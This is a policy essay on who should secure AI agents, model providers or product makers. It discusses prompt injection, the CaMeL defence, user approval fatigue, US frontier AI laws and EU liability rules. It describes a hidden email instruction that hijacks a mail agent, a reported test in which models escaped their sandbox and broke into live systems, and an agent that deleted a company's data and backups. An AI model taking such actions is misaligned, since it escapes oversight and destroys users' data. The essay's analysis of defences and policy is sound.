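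The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 calls agent security "a shared responsibility". It asks model developers to defend against prompt injection and against memory poisoning, in which an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent's memory. It leaves sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring and logs mostly to the companies that deploy agents. This division suits the Forum's members, which are model providers, but it is also technically sound, because limits outside the model don't depend on how the model behaves. The brief describes what each party can do but doesn't settle who has to act when a provider and a product maker each leave a problem to the other.

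### What model providers can control

Training is a provider's most efficient control because it affects every product that uses the model. For example, a provider can train a model to give a stranger's text less authority than the user's. Providers can also add classifiers that check what the model reads, what it writes or its internal activity for signs of an attack. Neither method stops every attack, as the public contests against agents showed.

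Providers can also monitor how customers use a model, set terms and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the 832 hacking accounts in Guru and colleagues' study. But this control can be uncertain. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball noted that Manus ran on Claude even though Anthropic disallowed the use of Claude in China and was supposed to monitor for it. He didn't examine how Manus got access. Manus's co-founder soon confirmed publicly that it used Claude, so after that Anthropic could have acted even if its monitoring had missed the product.

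Other customers hide their use of a model. Some attackers buy access from illegal resellers, and Rescorla describes Chinese AI laboratories that sent requests through networks of intermediaries and mixed them with harmless ones. These laboratories were copying a model's abilities, not running agents, but the scale of one campaign suggests how hard hidden use is to find. Moonshot AI, one of the laboratories, made over 3 million exchanges. OpenAI reportedly served more than 2 billion requests a day in 2025, so at a provider of that size the whole campaign would be about 0.15% of one day's traffic.

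When a model provider closes a product maker's account, it also affects the maker's honest customers. Suppose 50 of an agent product's 200,000 users commit fraud with it. The provider can stop them by cutting off the product, but the other 199,950 users lose their agent too. The product maker could close only the 50 accounts because it knows its users, while the provider may see only one large customer.

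Cutting off a product maker's access to a model does little if the product maker can switch to another. Manus also used Qwen, and a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without the developer's permission, filters or refusal training.

Providers also lack information about what an action will do. A provider may see a command that deletes a storage volume without knowing whether the volume holds test data or a company's only records. The agent at PocketOS guessed wrong about this, and Anthropic would have had to guess too.

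### What product makers can control

The newsletter Gradient Flow recommends giving each agent its own identity, with permissions for its task, instead of letting it use an employee's login, which carries every permission the employee has collected over the years. It also recommends credentials that expire quickly, transaction limits, and separate permissions for reading and writing, so that an agent checking an invoice can't change the supplier's bank details.

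Some products already offer limits like these. The Forum's brief describes agents with a "logged out" mode, in which they act without the user's credentials, and connections that let a user grant one-time access to sensitive information. It also suggests letting a mail agent send messages only to approved recipients. An attacker who hijacked the agent then couldn't make it forward confidential mail to an unapproved address.

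The limits make agents less convenient to use. If a product withdrew permissions after every task, an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would have to ask for them again each day. Gradient Flow says most of these controls are unnecessary for an agent that only reads and whose mistakes are easy to correct.

Isolation fails if the sandbox is weaker than its operators think. Gradient Flow describes a test in which OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, left their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into live systems at Hugging Face. The testers had turned off the safety filters and overestimated the network isolation. Nobody appears to have noticed for days. OpenAI has far more security staff than most product makers, so a small company has little reason to trust a sandbox that nobody has tried to break.

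Backups limit the damage when other controls fail, but only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them. At PocketOS, one command deleted both the live data and the backups.

### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a design meant to stop prompt injection even when the model inside would fall for it. Suppose a user asks a mail agent to find the meeting time in Ana's last email and send it to Ben. CaMeL handles the request like this:

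1. A model that sees the user's request, but not the email, writes a short program: open Ana's last email, extract the meeting time, send the time to Ben.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the program's steps, opens the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the meeting time.
4. The interpreter keeps a record that the time came from Ana's email. Before sending it, the interpreter checks whether the product's rules allow information from that source to go to Ben.

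Now suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address. The model that writes the program never reads the instruction, and the second model, which reads the email, can't send anything. The instruction could still make the second model return the wrong time, so Ben might miss the meeting, but the invoices aren't forwarded. The Forum's brief calls this protection deterministic because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

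The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The design works poorly for requests such as "do whatever Ana's email asks", because the agent has to write its program before it reads the email. The Forum suggests combining fixed rules with classifiers, since fixed rules alone may restrict an agent too much.

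CaMeL also does little to prevent accidents that involve no attacker. At PocketOS, no outsider had instructed the agent to delete anything, so CaMeL would have stopped the deletion only if somebody had already written a rule against it.

### Whether people read approval requests

A product that asks before taking irreversible actions protects its users only if they consider the question. The Forum warns that some people click through such requests, which may create "the illusion of oversight", and says the effect of fatigue needs study. In the experiment Anthropic reported, paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. People might be more careful with their own files than the testers were, or less careful because months of harmless requests have led them to expect another.

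User approval at that level adds little to other defences. If hidden instructions fool an agent in 4% of attacks and users refuse 13.6% of the resulting requests, about 3.5% of attacks still succeed, whereas withholding the agent's permission to take the requested action would stop them all.

Asking less often might help. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible. If the same share applied to an agent that takes 50 consequential actions a day, asking only about the irreversible ones would interrupt the user two or three times a week instead of 50 times a day. To test whether people then refuse dangerous commands more often, a product maker could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of one. This approach is limited when many agents work in parallel because, as the Forum notes, nobody can practically review each output.

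### American laws that apply to model developers

Product makers hold some of the most reliable controls, but the main American laws on AI catastrophes don't require them to use any. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer has duties such as publishing a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

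| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but risk plans and audits from 2028 |
| Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Does it cover a company that only builds on another's model? | No | No | No |

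The last row follows from how the laws define a frontier developer. The text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA defines one as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same words, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differs only slightly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that, under the New York law, companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, including through a paid interface, are not frontier developers. A product maker could earn $5 billion a year from agents running on Claude and have no duties under any of the three laws, as long as it trained no frontier model itself.

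Fine-tuning makes the boundary less clear, because a company that fine-tunes a model partly trains it. In California and New York, the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, so a product maker that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a downloaded model would almost certainly not be covered. Illinois lawmakers had drafted an explicit rule that the original developer would not be responsible for a version modified by an outsider, and that the outsider would be responsible only if it met the definition itself. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed deleting the rule, and the enacted law doesn't contain it.

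The authorities may still receive some information about products. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving its model, such as a loss of control that injures someone, even if the model was inside another company's product. But the developer has to learn of the incident first, and these laws don't require the product maker to inform the developer. All three states accept reports from the public, so a product maker or an injured customer could report voluntarily. Accidents like those at Replit and PocketOS wouldn't count as critical safety incidents, because nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion.

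New York's Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else, such as the product maker, was responsible for a harm. The Act gives the product maker no safety duties, but other laws still apply to both companies, so a customer could sue for breach of contract, for example.

Illinois's audits won't fill this gap. The state's law requires an independent audit, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor will check whether a large developer has met the law's requirements, including the promises in its own risk plan. But nobody has to test the model in the harnesses that customers use, which is where the experiments with ARTEMIS and Incalmo found unexpected abilities.

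California's lawmakers deliberately kept SB 53 narrow. Its opening findings include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledge that those companies' models may need further legislation later. The findings don't mention the possibility that a small company could build something dangerous from a large company's model. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047, an earlier bill intended to prevent catastrophic harm, which the governor vetoed.

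### European rules for models, systems and products

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and inform the companies that build on them. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. A company that puts another company's model into its own agent becomes the provider of an AI system. If the Act classes that system as high-risk, the company must manage its risks, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it.

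The duties for models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July to postpone them. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure now have until December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems inside products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

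An agent that screens job applicants, as Manus could, would therefore come under the high-risk rules at the end of 2027. A mail agent probably won't, because the Act applies these rules only to listed uses, and tidying an inbox isn't one of them. The list is better suited to harms from sensitive decisions, such as rejecting an applicant, than to common-cause failures, because a product with an ordinary, unlisted use may have a million users.

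The EU's new liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation for a defect without having been negligent. The Directive's introductory text names developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. The Directive covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, a start date moved forward by one day in the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

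Suppose a family pays for an agent that organises email and photographs, and a hidden instruction in an email makes it delete ten years of pictures. The family could claim against the product maker if the agent lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. The maker is also liable for defective components. These probably include a model accessed through a paid interface, because the definition of a component covers digital services that a product needs to work.

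The family could also claim against the model provider if a defect in the model made the product defective. The provider would escape liability if it proved that the product's design was at fault, for example because its maker let the agent delete pictures permanently without a check. The attacker's part in the loss wouldn't reduce what either company owed, though the family's own fault might if they had turned off the approval step. Neither company could use a contract clause to avoid liability to the family.

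If the product maker is outside the EU, the Directive also lets an injured person claim against the maker's importer or authorised representative. But software that people download straight from a foreign website may have neither.

Most of the known accidents would still fall outside the Directive. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for destroyed or corrupted data only if it had no professional use, so PocketOS could not claim for its lost bookings. The Directive doesn't list a leak of private messages as a type of damage, though data protection law may help. The Directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a free agent such as OpenClaw deleted someone's inbox, that person might therefore have no claim against its developer.

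### Regulating uses or holding providers responsible

Supporters of regulation by use argue that the law should apply where the harm happens. A bank has to control its payments whether a clerk, an old program or an AI agent makes them. A rule about payments also covers agents built on downloaded models, which no provider controls, but not agents that only draft replies. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context supports this approach, as does the Carnegie Endowment's view that the model is a poor target for regulation. However, regulation by use can make the right company responsible without preventing the loss. American stockbrokers already had to put controls on automated orders, whatever software produced them, when Knight Capital lost over $460 million.

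Ball's essay on Manus gives a reason to doubt that regulating AI by its field of use suits general-purpose agents. Every use in Manus's demonstration video was in employment, property or finance, which are all heavily regulated. More than 15 American states were then discussing bills on algorithmic discrimination. Ball wrote that under such laws, a user of Manus would plausibly have had to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan, and its maker would have faced extensive paperwork as both developer and deployer. An agent can move from one field to another within an hour, so its maker could face the rules of all of them. Ball opposes much technology regulation, but this objection doesn't depend on his wider views. He suggested a "realistic approach to AI liability" as a better place to start.

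Regulators who each cover one field could also miss failures that share a cause. If a faulty update made agents delete records in hospitals, banks and shops on the same day, each regulator might see only a few minor incidents.

The inheritance view supports holding model providers responsible, because a few companies could then correct faults in many products at once. A large provider can usually pay for damage, whereas a startup that causes a large loss may go bankrupt. If providers had to pay, they would also have a reason to supervise their customers, for example by refusing to serve products that delete records without keeping a recoverable copy.

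But holding model providers fully responsible would make them liable for choices they can't see, such as PocketOS's use of a token with too much access. They might respond by serving only large companies whose designs they had approved. Other product makers would then turn to downloaded models, so the law would push them away from the companies best able to monitor them.

Recent American proposals still focus on model developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft federal bill that would have the government license the auditors that large frontier developers hire. An Illinois bill would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they meet conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. Someone harmed by an agent might then be able to recover money only from the product maker, which could be small and uninsured.

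The two approaches can work together, because they suit different failures. Providers are best placed to reduce hijacking through training, and product makers can most easily prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS. A law could use reach and access to identify the products most likely to fail on a large scale, which neither a list of sensitive uses nor a threshold for training compute does. It might apply to any maker with more than 100,000 agents that can move money or delete records without a person's approval. Those makers would have to release updates in stages, keep recoverable copies and report serious failures. Such a law would cover a popular mail agent whichever model it ran on, and it would exempt small trials.

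### Evidence that would show which approach works

The EU's liability rules create a useful comparison, because they protect private data but not business data. Many agent products serve both kinds of customer with the same models. Researchers could measure destructive accidents per 10 million actions before and after the rules begin, and calculate

effect of liability = change in the rate for private users − change in the rate for business users

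Suppose the number of accidents per 10 million actions falls from 4 to 2 for private users and from 4 to 3 for business users. The rate fell by one more for private users, which suggests that liability prevented one accident per 10 million actions beyond any other improvements. This comparison would miss the benefit if a product maker responded to liability by making the same improvements for both groups, so researchers should also follow similar products not sold in the EU.

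Comparing logs from several products could separate the model provider's effect on safety from the product maker's. When a provider retrains a model to resist prompt injection, successful attacks should become rarer in every product that uses it, including those that changed nothing else. If a product maker adopts a design such as CaMeL, attacks should succeed less often in that product, whichever model its customers choose. Regulators could then place duties on the party whose changes prevent more harm for the same money.

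To measure the effect of bans separately, providers could share in confidence how many of the groups they ban return within a month through a new account or another provider. If 90% returned, bans would do little more than delay them, and money spent on protecting victims would probably do more good. A return rate of only 10% would strengthen the case for making providers monitor their customers. Groups that switched to downloaded models would be the hardest to count, though decoy computers might detect some that reused the same tools and servers.
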